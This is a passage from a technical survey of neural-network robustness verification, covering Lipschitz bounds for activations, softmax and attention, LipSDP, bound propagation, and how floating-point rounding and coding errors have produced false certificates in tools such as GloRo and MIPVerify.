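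The shift is exact only in real arithmetic. In floating point, it can wipe out small values. At t = −20 the sigmoid is about 2.06 × 10⁻⁹, which float32 stores accurately. The shifted value is about −0.499999998, which float32 rounds to −0.5, losing the small value. If the next weight is 2³⁰ and its bias is 0, the original network passes on about 2.2 and the rewritten one passes on 0. A weight that large is artificial, but the same loss occurs with ordinary weights on a smaller scale. Softplus also introduces a rounding error when the computer stores the new bias, because ln 2 has no exact floating-point representation.

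Convolutional layers need some care even in exact arithmetic. Many of them pad the image with zeros, which are not outputs of the activation function. A filter at the edge of the image therefore covers fewer neurons than one in the middle, so W·φ(0) differs between them. A convolution usually has one bias per output channel, and a single bias cannot equal both values. Padding the rewritten layer with −φ(0) instead of 0 fixes this.

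### Sorting as an activation function

An activation function that mixes coordinates, as max-pooling does, needs its own proof of a Lipschitz constant for whole vectors. The proof is short for GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018, *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*). With groups of two, the function is called MaxMin, and it turns (1, 3) into (3, 1) and leaves (3, 1) unchanged. As long as the order within each group stays the same, sorting only rearranges coordinates, which preserves length. As the input moves in a straight line from a to a′, the order may change at a few points, but the output doesn't jump there because the two coordinates that swap are equal. The output therefore traces a path exactly as long as the input's, and its endpoints cannot be further apart than that, so L = 1.

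GroupSort also maps zero to zero, and it introduces no rounding because it only compares numbers. It breaks only one of Murray's four assumptions, that the activation function is pointwise.

It is used because it affects how much a network can express once its Lipschitz constant is capped. Brau and colleagues point out that, with two classes, the ideal score would be the distance to the decision boundary, because the certified radius would then equal the true one. The gradient of that distance has length 1 almost everywhere. Anil and colleagues prove that a network with this property computes a linear function if its weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 and its activations are pointwise, 1-Lipschitz and never decreasing, which includes ReLU, tanh and sigmoid (scaled or not). The network's gradient is a product of weight matrices and activation slopes, none of which can lengthen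 a vector, so it can have length 1 only if none of them shortens it. But a never-decreasing function with slopes of at most 1 that isn't a straight line must have a slope below 1 somewhere.

The absolute value of a single input x illustrates the effect of this. ReLU can build it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two matrices of norm √2. The product bound is 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant, so a verifier using it would certify half the true distance. With MaxMin, the first matrix maps x to (x, −x)/√2, the activation sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second matrix takes the dot product with (1, −1)/√2 to give |x|. Both matrices have norm 1, so the product bound is exact.

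Anil and colleagues also measured the effect by training networks on a task whose ideal solution is a cone of slope 1 and whose best possible score is 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks scored 0.49, MaxMin networks 0.88, and networks that sorted each whole layer 1.00. Going from three layers to seven barely helped ReLU, which rose from 0.46 to 0.49, but it raised MaxMin from 0.72 to 0.88. On handwritten digits, ReLU networks that were allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10 reached only about 8. Networks that sort whole layers are often harder to train than MaxMin networks, so most people use MaxMin in practice.

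GroupSort networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on any closed and bounded set of inputs if the weights after the first layer are constrained by their largest row sum. Anil and colleagues left open whether this also holds when the constraint is on spectral norms instead, the case that matters most for Euclidean certificates.

### Is mixing coordinates necessary?

For Euclidean distance, a pointwise activation apparently suffices. The absolute value always has slope 1 or −1, so it never shortens the gradient, and the theorem doesn't cover it because it decreases for negative inputs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a version called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 1/2, it is MaxMin up to a rotation. For example, rotating (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−2, 4)/√2, taking the absolute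 value of the first coordinate gives (2, 4)/√2, and rotating back gives (3, 1), which is the sorted pair. The weight matrices on either side can absorb the rotations.

So the two activations should be equally expressive, and the measurements are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, at radius 36/255, a LipNeXt network had a verified robust accuracy of 72.7% with MaxMin and 72.9% with β = 1/2. LipNeXt's default, β = 3/4, reached 73.2%, and taking the absolute value of every coordinate gave 72.5%. These small differences give no reason to prefer mixing coordinates.

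LipNeXt is also the best evidence that Lipschitz certification can work on large networks. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, and the training algorithm moves them along the set of orthogonal matrices instead of correcting them afterwards. In place of convolutions it shifts some channels by one pixel, which merely rearranges numbers and so also has constant 1. The largest version has about two billion parameters. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, Hu and colleagues report the following results:

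| Radius ε | Correct without perturbation | Verified robust accuracy | Best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7%, with extra generated training images |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

A 512-million-parameter version trained with generated images classifies 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its verified robust accuracy is 81.7% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. These radii are small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, moves each value by about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255.

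A suitable skip connection can also restore the expressive power that ReLU lost. The layer x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, although the usual rule for skip connections would give a bound of 1 + 2 = 3. Several published layers generalise this one to matrices, with a proof that the whole layer has constant 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) shows that ReLU networks of this residual kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output.

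When distance instead means the largest change in any coordinate, preserving the gradient isn't enough, and mixing coordinates does help. Zhang and colleagues, whose result on logical AND limits networks with pointwise activations, prove a companion result about finding the largest of d numbers between 0 and 1, or more generally the k-th largest. Both are 1-Lipschitz functions, yet any network with pointwise 1-Lipschitz activations and weights constrained for this distance must be wrong by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some input. Always answering 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, so for large d such a network's worst-case error can be hardly better than that of a constant. The theorem also covers the absolute value, which preserves the gradient.

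MaxMin only partly solves this problem, because each layer compares pairs. Finding the largest of d numbers takes about log₂ d rounds of pairwise comparison, and Zhang and colleagues show that a network with fewer layers fails however wide it is. Some logical functions of d inputs need a depth proportional to d. Their design, SortNet, sorts all the inputs of each neuron and takes a weighted sum. This sorting is slow, so they choose weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ from each rank to the next. The weighted sum then equals the average result of a fast random procedure that keeps each number with probability 1 − ρ, replaces the others with 0, and takes the maximum. The numbers must be nonnegative for this to work, so SortNet takes absolute values. Its verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.94% for changes of up to 2/255 per value and 40.39% for 8/255. In the 2026 competition, a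 strong verifier reached 66.04% at the 2/255 limit, on a different type of network.

### Softmax, normalisation and attention

Softmax turns n scores into n positive numbers that add up to 1. A verifier can ignore it at the end of a classifier, because it never changes which score is largest. Inside a network, its Lipschitz constant matters, and papers have often used the wrong value. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that the constant is 1/2, and lists nine papers that use 1 and one that reports 1/4. Using 1 is safe but gives looser bounds than necessary, while using 1/4 is unsafe because the output can move more than a quarter as far as the input. For example, moving the input from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1) moves the output from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.55, 0.45), which is half as far.

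The proof that 1/2 is always enough bounds a variance. If softmax outputs the probabilities p, its rate of change along a unit vector v is (diag(p) − ppᵀ)v. Multiplying this on the left by vᵀ gives the variance of a random variable that equals vᵢ with probability pᵢ. The entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2, and a variable confined to a range of width r has variance at most r²/4, so the variance is at most 1/2. Nair extends the bound to every ℓp norm. In Euclidean distance with more than two coordinates, the largest rate of change gets arbitrarily close to 1/2 without reaching it when two scores are equal and far above the others.

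Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It has no Lipschitz constant, because it sends (s, −s) to (1, −1) and (−s, s) to (−1, 1) for every positive s. As s shrinks, the inputs get arbitrarily close together while the outputs do not change. Software normally adds a small number η to the variance before taking the square root, which gives a finite constant, 1/√η. With the common choice η = 10⁻⁵, the constant is about 316 for each such layer, and the product over a few layers is too large to be useful. Batch normalisation is much easier to verify, because after training it divides by fixed numbers, so a verifier can treat it as part of the weights.

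Dot-product self-attention is the central operation in transformers, the networks behind current language models. It takes a sequence of vectors called tokens. For each token, it computes dot products with all the tokens, applies softmax to get weights, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens, with learned matrices applied at several points. Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, but *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that the whole operation has no global Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm.

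Three tokens that are single numbers, (t, s, −s), are enough to see why. Leave out the learned matrices. The output for the token t is

(t·e^(t²) + s·e^(ts) − s·e^(−ts)) / (e^(t²) + e^(ts) + e^(−ts)).

At t = 0 all the weights are equal, so the output is the plain average, 0. If t increases slightly, weight moves from −s to s, and it moves faster when s is larger. The slope at t = 0 is 1/3 + 2s²/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. In general, the slope contains the variance of the other tokens, which has no upper bound.

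If the inputs are bounded, however, a constant does exist. Luo and colleagues collect several such local bounds. One of them, due to Castin and colleagues, says that for n tokens in a ball of radius R around zero the constant is at most

√3·‖W_V‖₂·√(‖A‖₂²·R⁴·(4n + 1) + n),

where W_V is the matrix applied to the tokens being averaged and A combines the matrices that enter the dot products. With 100 tokens, R = 10 and both norms equal to 1, this is about 3,470. The bound grows with the square of R, so a verifier now needs to know how large the tokens can get before it can say how sensitive the layer is. Biases and φ(0) cancel out of the ordinary product bound, but here they come back in through R.

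Another approach is to change the attention mechanism. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with minus the squared distance between two tokens, and use the same learned matrix for both. Their version has a global Lipschitz constant, and the bound on it grows roughly like √N·log N for N tokens. For one attention head of width 64 and 100 tokens, this bound is about 14 times the norms of the weight matrices, however large the tokens are. A later design, LipsFormer, compares tokens by the angle between them and replaces layer normalisation with a version that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These changes have been more useful for stabilising training than for certification. Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

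### Step functions

A step function's output changes by 1 between −δ and δ for every positive δ, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L, and no Lipschitz certificate can be computed through that layer. Networks that round their internal values to a few levels have the same problem, with several smaller jumps instead of one large one. Even a continuous function can lack a finite L, as √|t| does because its slope is unbounded near zero. The exponential eᵗ has no finite L over all inputs, but it has one on any bounded range.

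A verifier can sometimes stop before the jump. A step neuron with weights w and bias b in the first hidden layer cannot switch within ε of x if

|w·x + b| > ‖w‖₂·ε.

If this holds for every neuron in the layer, nothing after the layer changes, so the prediction is certainly robust. This is a Lipschitz certificate for the part of the network before the steps. It fails if even one neuron is near its threshold, which is nearly always the case in a layer with a thousand neurons. Methods that go through the possible cases are better suited to such networks.

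### LipSDP and slope restriction

A Lipschitz constant says how steep an activation function can be but ignores whether it goes up or down. For ReLU, the slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1. The Lipschitz condition only says that it lies between −1 and 1. LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the extra information to get smaller constants for whole networks. It requires numbers α and β such that

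α ≤ (φ(s) − φ(t))/(s − t) ≤ β for all s ≠ t.

This condition is called slope restriction. ReLU and tanh satisfy it with [0, 1], sigmoid with [0, 1/4], and GELU with about [−0.129, 1.129], where the lower bound is negative because GELU decreases over part of the negative axis. The absolute value has [−1, 1], so for it the condition adds nothing to the Lipschitz constant.

Write Δa for the change in a neuron's input between two network inputs, and Δz for the change in its output. With slopes in [0, 1], every neuron satisfies

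Δz·(Δa − Δz) ≥ 0,

because Δz has the same sign as Δa and is no larger. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative number λ, adds them up, and looks for the λs that prove the smallest Lipschitz constant.

The two-neuron network from before, with margin ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(4x₂), is small enough to do by hand. The task is to find the smallest L for which some λ₁ and λ₂ make

L²·‖Δx‖₂² − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)² − 2λ₁Δz₁(Δx₁ − Δz₁) − 2λ₂Δz₂(4Δx₂ − Δz₂) ≥ 0

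for all values of Δx and Δz. For changes that can really occur, the λ terms subtract something nonnegative, so the inequality implies |Δz₁ − Δz₂| ≤ L·‖Δx‖₂, which is the Lipschitz condition for the margin. The solution is λ₁ = 17, λ₂ = 17/16 and L = √17 ≈ 4.12. That is the exact constant, where the product bound gave 5.66, and the certified radius at (3, 0.5) rises from 0.177 to 0.243. LipSDP isn't exact in general. It is also much more expensive than multiplying norms, because it has to solve an optimisation problem over a matrix with a row for every neuron.

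The original method contained a mistake. It also allowed inequalities that couple two neurons in a layer:

(Δz₁ − Δz₂)·((Δa₁ − Δa₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)) ≥ 0.

The coupled inequality can fail because it compares how the two neurons change between network inputs, and they may be on different parts of the curve. It looks plausible because both neurons apply the same function φ, so slope restriction does hold between the two points a₁ and a₂ for any one network input. Pauli and colleagues later published a counterexample. A simple one is f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), which rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from −1 to 1. Both neurons receive the same change, so Δa₁ − Δa₂ = 0, and the coupled inequality becomes −(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² ≥ 0. That forces Δz₁ = Δz₂, so LipSDP would return L = 0, as if f were constant. A verifier using that value would certify every prediction at every radius. The corrected method keeps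 only the inequalities for single neurons.

MaxMin isn't slope-restricted. If its input goes from (1, 2) to (1, 3), the first output goes from 2 to 3 even though the first input doesn't change. In 2024 Pauli and colleagues extended LipSDP to MaxMin and GroupSort by using inequalities that these functions do satisfy. For instance, sorting a group leaves its sum unchanged, so the changes in its outputs must have the same sum as the changes in its inputs.

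### What solvers and bound propagation need

Verifiers outside the Lipschitz family ask for quite different properties, and none of them cares about φ(0).

| Verifier | What it needs from φ | MaxMin | Sigmoid | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Lipschitz constants | a finite constant for the vector map | yes | yes | no |
| LipSDP | slope bounds, or another quadratic inequality | with the 2024 extension | yes | no |
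| SMT and mixed-integer solvers | finitely many linear pieces | exact | only an enclosure | exact, apart from ties |
| CROWN and DeepPoly | linear bounds above and below on any interval | yes | yes | yes |

Solver-based verifiers need piecewise-linear functions because they reason with linear constraints and a choice of cases. Mixing coordinates is no obstacle, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). A step function needs only a switch d that is 0 or 1, with output y = d and the constraints

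−M·(1 − d) ≤ t ≤ M·d,

where M is larger than any size t can reach. Mixed-integer solvers can't express a strict inequality, so this encoding allows both outputs at t = 0. That can cost a proof but never makes one false. A sigmoid has no linear pieces at all. The solver can enclose its curve between piecewise-linear functions, which keeps the verifier sound, but the verifier is then no longer complete for the original network, because a counterexample may exist only in the gap between the curve and its enclosure.

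CROWN and DeepPoly are bound-propagation methods that enclose each activation between two straight lines. They first bound the neuron's input by an interval, and the lines only have to be valid on that interval. Almost any function has such lines, including a step function. Products have linear bounds too. For example, if x ≥ l and y ≥ k, then (x − l)(y − k) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xy ≥ kx + ly − lk. So these methods can handle the products inside attention on a bounded region without a global Lipschitz constant.

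Take tanh on the interval [0, 2] as an example. The curve bends downwards there, so the straight line between its endpoints lies below it. That line has slope tanh(2)/2 ≈ 0.482. Sliding a parallel line up until it only just touches the curve gives an upper bound:

0.482t ≤ tanh(t) ≤ 0.482t + 0.283.

Now suppose two hidden neurons both compute tanh(t), and the margin is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The true margin is always 0.1, but the verifier bounds the neurons separately. It uses the lower line for the first and the upper line for the second, and gets a lower bound of 0.1 − 0.283 = −0.183, so it can't certify the input.

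Splitting the interval at t = 1 solves the problem. The new lines are about 0.08 apart on [0, 1] and about 0.04 apart on [1, 2], so the margin is at least 0.01 on the first half and 0.05 on the second. Both margins are positive, which proves the property on the whole interval. Branch and bound for ReLU networks also works by splitting, but the natural place to split is always zero, where the function has a corner and is exactly linear on each side. A smooth curve has no such point, so each split tightens the enclosure without making it exact, and the verifier has to choose where to split.

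GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024 as part of α,β-CROWN, chooses where to split each function using a precomputed table of good split points for many intervals. To decide which neuron to split next, it estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound. It handles sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU, as well as operations with several inputs, such as the multiplications in transformers.

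## Rounding in the verifier's own calculations

Errors in a verifier's own calculations can make its certificates false, even if the network computes with exact real numbers. The causes include rounding, methods that approach a bound from the wrong side, and coding errors.

### Spectral norms from below and from above

The check margin > L·ε needs an upper bound on every layer's spectral norm, but power iteration, the usual method, produces a lower bound. It starts with a random vector v₁ and repeatedly computes

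vᵢ₊₁ = MᵀM·vᵢ,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Every multiplication favours the direction that M lengthens most, so v gradually turns towards it. The estimate after n steps is ‖Mvₙ‖₂/‖vₙ‖₂, the factor by which M lengthens vₙ. Since the spectral norm is the largest such factor for any vector, the estimate can't exceed it.

The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has spectral norm 1.618034. Starting from (1, 0), power iteration gives the estimates 1, 1.581, 1.6172 and 1.61802. With other starting vectors, the estimates may never get close to the norm. For diag(4, 1) and the starting vector (0, 1), every estimate is 1, although the norm is 4. A random starting vector is almost never exactly that bad, but one that is nearly as bad can keep the estimate near 1 for several steps, so that it appears to have converged before it starts to rise.

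Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues published in 2023, approaches the norm from above. It sets A₀ = M and then repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose:

A_k = A_{k−1}ᵀ·A_{k−1}.

The bound follows from two facts about any matrix A. The singular values of AᵀA are the squares of those of A, so ‖AᵀA‖₂ = ‖A‖₂². Also, ‖A‖₂ ≤ ‖A‖_F, where the Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. That sum equals the sum of all the squared singular values, so it is at least the square of the largest one. Applying the first fact n times gives ‖Aₙ‖₂ = ‖M‖₂^(2ⁿ). Taking the root and then applying the second fact gives

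‖M‖₂ = ‖Aₙ‖₂^(1/2ⁿ) ≤ ‖Aₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

For the toy matrix, the bounds for n = 0, 1 and 2 are 1.732, 1.627 and 1.6181, and at n = 3 the bound exceeds the true norm by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. In general, the Frobenius norm of a matrix with r nonzero singular values is at most √r times its spectral norm, and the root reduces that factor to r^(1/2ⁿ⁺¹). For a 128 × 128 weight matrix, the bound can be 11.3 times too large at n = 0, but is at most 0.06% too large at n = 12. The iterations are worthwhile because the excess factors multiply across layers. Murray found that the plain Frobenius norm and a similar closed formula were 4 to 16 times too large on each hidden layer of a set of trained networks, for a combined factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ over a whole network.

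### Three flaws in the GloRo certifier

GloRo, a training method by Leino and colleagues, comes with a certifier that uses power iteration. Tobler and colleagues found three further flaws in the certifier's code. Two are coding errors that would give wrong answers even with exact arithmetic, and the third is a rounding error.

One coding error is in the power iteration. The program has to rescale v to length 1 after every step, or its entries may overflow. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divided by ‖v‖₂ + 10⁻⁹ instead of ‖v‖₂. The added term matters in practice only when v is very short, which happens when a layer's weights are small. In a toy network whose first layer has a single weight of 10⁻⁵, multiplying by MᵀM turns a vector of length 1 into one of length 10⁻¹⁰, and the faulty rescaling brings its length back to only about 0.09. Later steps shrink it further. The code's estimate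 of the layer's norm was 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low, and its constant for the margin was 1.89 × 10⁻⁵ when the true value is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The error can be far larger than 6%. Tobler and colleagues trained a network with no special robustness on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, and it classified 98.45% of the test images correctly. They then halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer, doubled those in the last layer, and repeated this many times. Because ReLU(t/2) = ReLU(t)/2, the two changes cancel, so the network's outputs and its product bound stay essentially the same. But the weights in the second-to-last layer eventually became so small that the code badly underestimated the layer's norm. The certifier then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the test images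 it had certified.

The other coding error occurs when classes tie for the highest score. GloRo's artificial class should get the highest value of yᵢ + ε·Lᵢⱼ over all the classes i other than the winner j, and the certificate fails if this exceeds the winner's score. The code left out every class whose score equalled the winner's, not just the winner. In a toy network with scores 0.9x and −0.9x, the input 0 lies on the decision boundary and both scores are 0. The artificial class should score 1.8ε, but the code left out both real classes and gave it a score of minus infinity, so it certified the input for every ε. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks, a simple search found inputs whose scores were all 0, and the code certified those for every ε too.

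The rounding error appears in a network with scores wx and −wx, where w ≈ 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ is the smallest positive float32 number with a full-length significand. The true constant L for the margin is 2w ≈ 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, but the code computed 0. This is probably because computing a vector's length involves squaring its entries. The square of 2w is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶, far below the smallest positive float32 number, so it rounds to 0. With L = 0, the certifier treats the network as insensitive to its input, so it certified every output at every distance.

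### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The programmer states what each procedure requires of its inputs and guarantees about its result, and Dafny accepts the program only if it can prove the guarantee. The main guarantee is that if the program certifies an output vector at distance ε, any network and input that produce this vector are robust at ε, provided that the constants computed for the network are valid, which a separate guarantee covers. The error about ties would break the main guarantee, and either of the other two flaws would break the one about the constants.

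Dafny compiles real numbers to exact fractions, so additions, multiplications and divisions never round. Square roots are a problem, since most of them aren't fractions. The program uses Heron's method, which starts with a number r ≥ √x and repeatedly replaces it with

(r + x/r)/2.

The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product. Here the product is x, so r never drops below √x. An overestimate is safe, so the program can stop at any time. It stops when a step changes r by 10⁻¹¹ or less. For the network with weights near 10⁻³⁸, this gives a constant of 7.28 × 10⁻¹², or 2⁻³⁷, because Heron's method starts at 1 and roughly halves r at each step until it stops. The true constant is more than 10²⁶ times smaller.

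Gram iteration with fractions has another problem, which is that squaring a matrix roughly doubles the number of digits in every entry. After each step, the program therefore divides the matrix by a bound on its Frobenius norm and cuts every entry off after 16 decimal places. If this turns a matrix B into B′, then by the triangle inequality

‖B‖₂ ≤ ‖B′‖₂ + ‖B − B′‖₂.

The program computes a bound on the last term and adds it, which keeps the final result an upper bound.

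Tobler and colleagues compared their certifier with GloRo's own on three networks trained by GloRo:

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy | Verified robust accuracy, Dafny | Same, GloRo's certifier | Time to bound the norms, Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

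The verified program certifies almost as many inputs as the unverified one. On MNIST, it certified 95.74% of the test images, including misclassified ones. No sound certifier could exceed 97.46%, because attacks changed the network's answer on the other 2.54%. Once the program has the norms, it takes about 8 milliseconds to certify an output, regardless of the network's size. The CIFAR-10 norms take so long to compute because each image has 3,072 values, which makes the first weight matrix very large.

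The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its proof assumes some standard mathematical results, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts behind Gram iteration. The guarantee covers only networks that compute with exact real numbers, so Murray could still find false certificates for float32 networks.

### Gram iteration in float64

Nineteen hours is a long time to wait for a few matrix norms, and the exact fractions turn out to be mostly unnecessary. Murray's version does the matrix multiplications in float64, which is by far the largest part of the work, and keeps a running bound on the rounding error. It starts with A = M and repeats four steps n times:

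1. Compute N = AᵀA in float64 and check that every entry is finite.
2. Compute c, an upper bound on ‖N‖_F, and ξ, an upper bound on the rounding error in N.
3. Divide N by c exactly, using fractions, and round the result to float64. This is the new A. Compute t, an upper bound on the error from this rounding.
4. Store c and δ = t + ξ/c.

It then sets s to an upper bound on ‖A‖_F for the last A and works backwards through the stored values, from the last round to the first, each time replacing s with an upper bound on

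√(c·(s + δ)).

The final s is at least ‖M‖₂. To see why, take one round that turned A into A′. The exact product AᵀA differs from N by at most ξ, and N/c differs from A′ by at most t. By the triangle inequality,

‖A‖₂² = ‖AᵀA‖₂ ≤ ‖N‖₂ + ξ ≤ c·(‖A′‖₂ + t) + ξ = c·(‖A′‖₂ + δ).

So if s is at least ‖A′‖₂, then √(c·(s + δ)) is at least ‖A‖₂. Repeating this step backwards through all the rounds gives an upper bound on ‖M‖₂.

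The bound ξ comes from the standard analysis of rounding in sums. If A has p rows and q columns, each entry of AᵀA is a sum of p products, and

ξ = γ·F² + a·q, with γ = (1 + u)^p − 1,

where F is an upper bound on ‖A‖_F and a is a minute allowance for results too small for the format's full precision. For p = 3,072 in float64, γ is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹³. The upper bounds on Frobenius norms need similar care. The program adds up the squared entries in float64 and then enlarges the sum by the most that rounding could have taken from it.

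Dividing by c keeps the entries from overflowing. Even with a spectral norm of 1.618, twelve rounds without the division would give a matrix whose norm is about 10⁸⁵⁶, while the largest float64 value is near 10³⁰⁸. The square roots taken afterwards reduce the errors, since each one halves a small relative error.

The CIFAR-10 norms took 19.5 seconds to compute on a laptop, about 3,500 times less than Tobler and colleagues needed on a slightly older one. The MNIST norms took 5.5 seconds. For the three networks in the table, each layer's bound agreed with the exact-fraction result to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The program is fast partly because M and Mᵀ have the same spectral norm, so it can use either MᵀM or MMᵀ, whichever is smaller. For the first CIFAR-10 layer, that means a matrix with 512 rows instead of 3,072.

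Murray used the proof assistant Rocq to check the proof that the algorithm never underestimates a norm. But the certifier that runs the algorithm is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct, so it could still contain a coding error like GloRo's. Murray tested for this by comparing the certifier's real-arithmetic results with those of the Dafny program, and they matched exactly on all three networks.

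### Certified radii that are too large

Rounding also causes trouble when there are no norms to iterate for. A linear classifier with two classes answers according to the sign of w·x + b, and its distance from the decision boundary has an exact formula:

R = |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂.

For a linear classifier with weights w = (1, 1), bias b = −2²⁴ and input x = (2²⁴, 3), the exact robustness radius is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. In float32, 2²⁴ + 3 rounds to 2²⁴ + 4, so a certifier that adds b last returns 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and falsely certifies distances between the two values.

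Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for inputs in this gap. They moved from x towards the decision boundary as far as the computed radius allowed, then tried many neighbouring floating-point inputs. This changed the classifier's answer in more than 50% of cases for random linear classifiers, in up to 23% for a linear classifier on MNIST, and in up to 15% for a neural network whose radius came from a bound-propagation verifier. They measured the size of the change to x with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can round down. When they instead required a guaranteed upper bound on that size to be within the radius, the success rates were lower but above zero. The classifiers also ran in floating point, so their own rounding may explain some of the changed answers.

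Jin and colleagues show that no single constant can be subtracted from every radius to make it safe, because the overestimate depends on the number of input features and the number of operations. The errors they exploited ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³, and some of their attacks still succeeded with the radius reduced by 0.1.

### A complete verifier misled by its solver

MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues, would be sound and complete with exact arithmetic, but it passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver that works in floating point. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues tested MIPVerify on small networks in which one neuron has to compute ω − ω + 1 for a very large ω.

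The correct result is 1, but the order of operations depends on the solver, and adding 1 to ω first loses the 1 to rounding. In float64, for example, 2⁵⁴ + 1 rounds to 2⁵⁴, and subtracting 2⁵⁴ leaves 0. The neuron then appears to always output 0, so the network seems to give the same answer for every allowed input, although it doesn't. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 settings, with ω between 2⁵⁴ and 2⁷⁰, on three solvers: Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. In every setting, all three solvers reported that there was no counterexample, although one existed.

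Rounding in the network does not cause this failure. The network adds the 1 last, so its result is correct in float64 as well as in exact arithmetic, and MIPVerify's proof is false for both.

Such errors are hard to rule out by inspecting the verifier, because commercial solvers rearrange problems in unpublished ways. Before the main search, MIPVerify also replaces a ReLU with the constant 0 if it finds that the ReLU's input can never be positive. If rounding lowers the computed upper bound on that input to 0, MIPVerify could therefore remove a neuron that can be active. Szász and colleagues note that the attack relies on numerical errors in the solver that don't occur in bound-propagation verifiers with sound rounding.

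### Rounding outwards

Sound rounding usually means interval arithmetic with outward rounding. The program stores each quantity as an interval that contains the exact value, rounds every lower end down and rounds every upper end up. For addition, the rule is

[l, u] + [l′, u′] = [l + l′ rounded down, u + u′ rounded up].

In the calculation that led MIPVerify to a wrong conclusion, the float64 numbers on either side of 2⁵⁴ + 1 are 2⁵⁴ and 2⁵⁴ + 4. The sum becomes the interval between them, and subtracting 2⁵⁴ gives [0, 4]. This interval is wide, but it contains the correct value, 1, so the verifier cannot conclude that the neuron is stuck at 0. In the linear example, the numerator becomes [2, 4], and its lower end gives a safe radius of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, compared with the exact value of 2.12. Unlike a fixed safety constant, the interval widens exactly where the arithmetic is inaccurate. Jin and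 colleagues recommend this method for computing radii.

Outward rounding needs hardware and software that let the program choose the rounding direction. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe how this requirement limits PyRAT, one of the few general-purpose verifiers that offer outward rounding. PyRAT rounds outwards on ordinary processors, but constantly switching the rounding direction is slow. Its graphics-processor version relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over rounding, so it loses the guarantee. Tools that do round outwards on graphics processors use bound propagation, which is incomplete, and when they call a mixed-integer solver to settle the remaining cases, this reintroduces the solver's errors.

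Tsao and Talbot's tool, JET, gets completeness by searching with intervals, a method called continuous constraint programming. JET treats every neuron as an unknown with an interval and every equation in the network as a constraint. It also adds the negation of the property to be proved, so that any solution is a counterexample. JET then uses each constraint to narrow the interval of any variable in it. From x = y + z, for example, it narrows x using y and z, and y using x and z. If x lies in [0, 1], y in [2, 3] and z in [0, 5], the sum must lie in [2, 8], which doesn't overlap [0, 1], so this box of intervals contains no counterexample. When narrowing isn't enough, JET tests the midpoint of the box and, if that isn't a counterexample, cuts the box in half along its widest input. It has a proof once it has eliminated every box. If a box shrinks to a width of 10⁻⁶ without a decision, JET returns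 "unknown".

One experiment compared JET with four other tools on nine problems from the 2025 verification competition, each a network with one hidden layer, with a limit of five minutes per problem. The tools' built-in searches for adversarial examples were turned off to isolate the proof methods. α,β-CROWN reported two false properties as proved, one of them on both CPU and GPU. The GPU version of PyRAT reported the same two as proved. JET found counterexamples to both but ran out of time on the other seven problems. The outward-rounding version of PyRAT made no mistakes either, and settled one problem.

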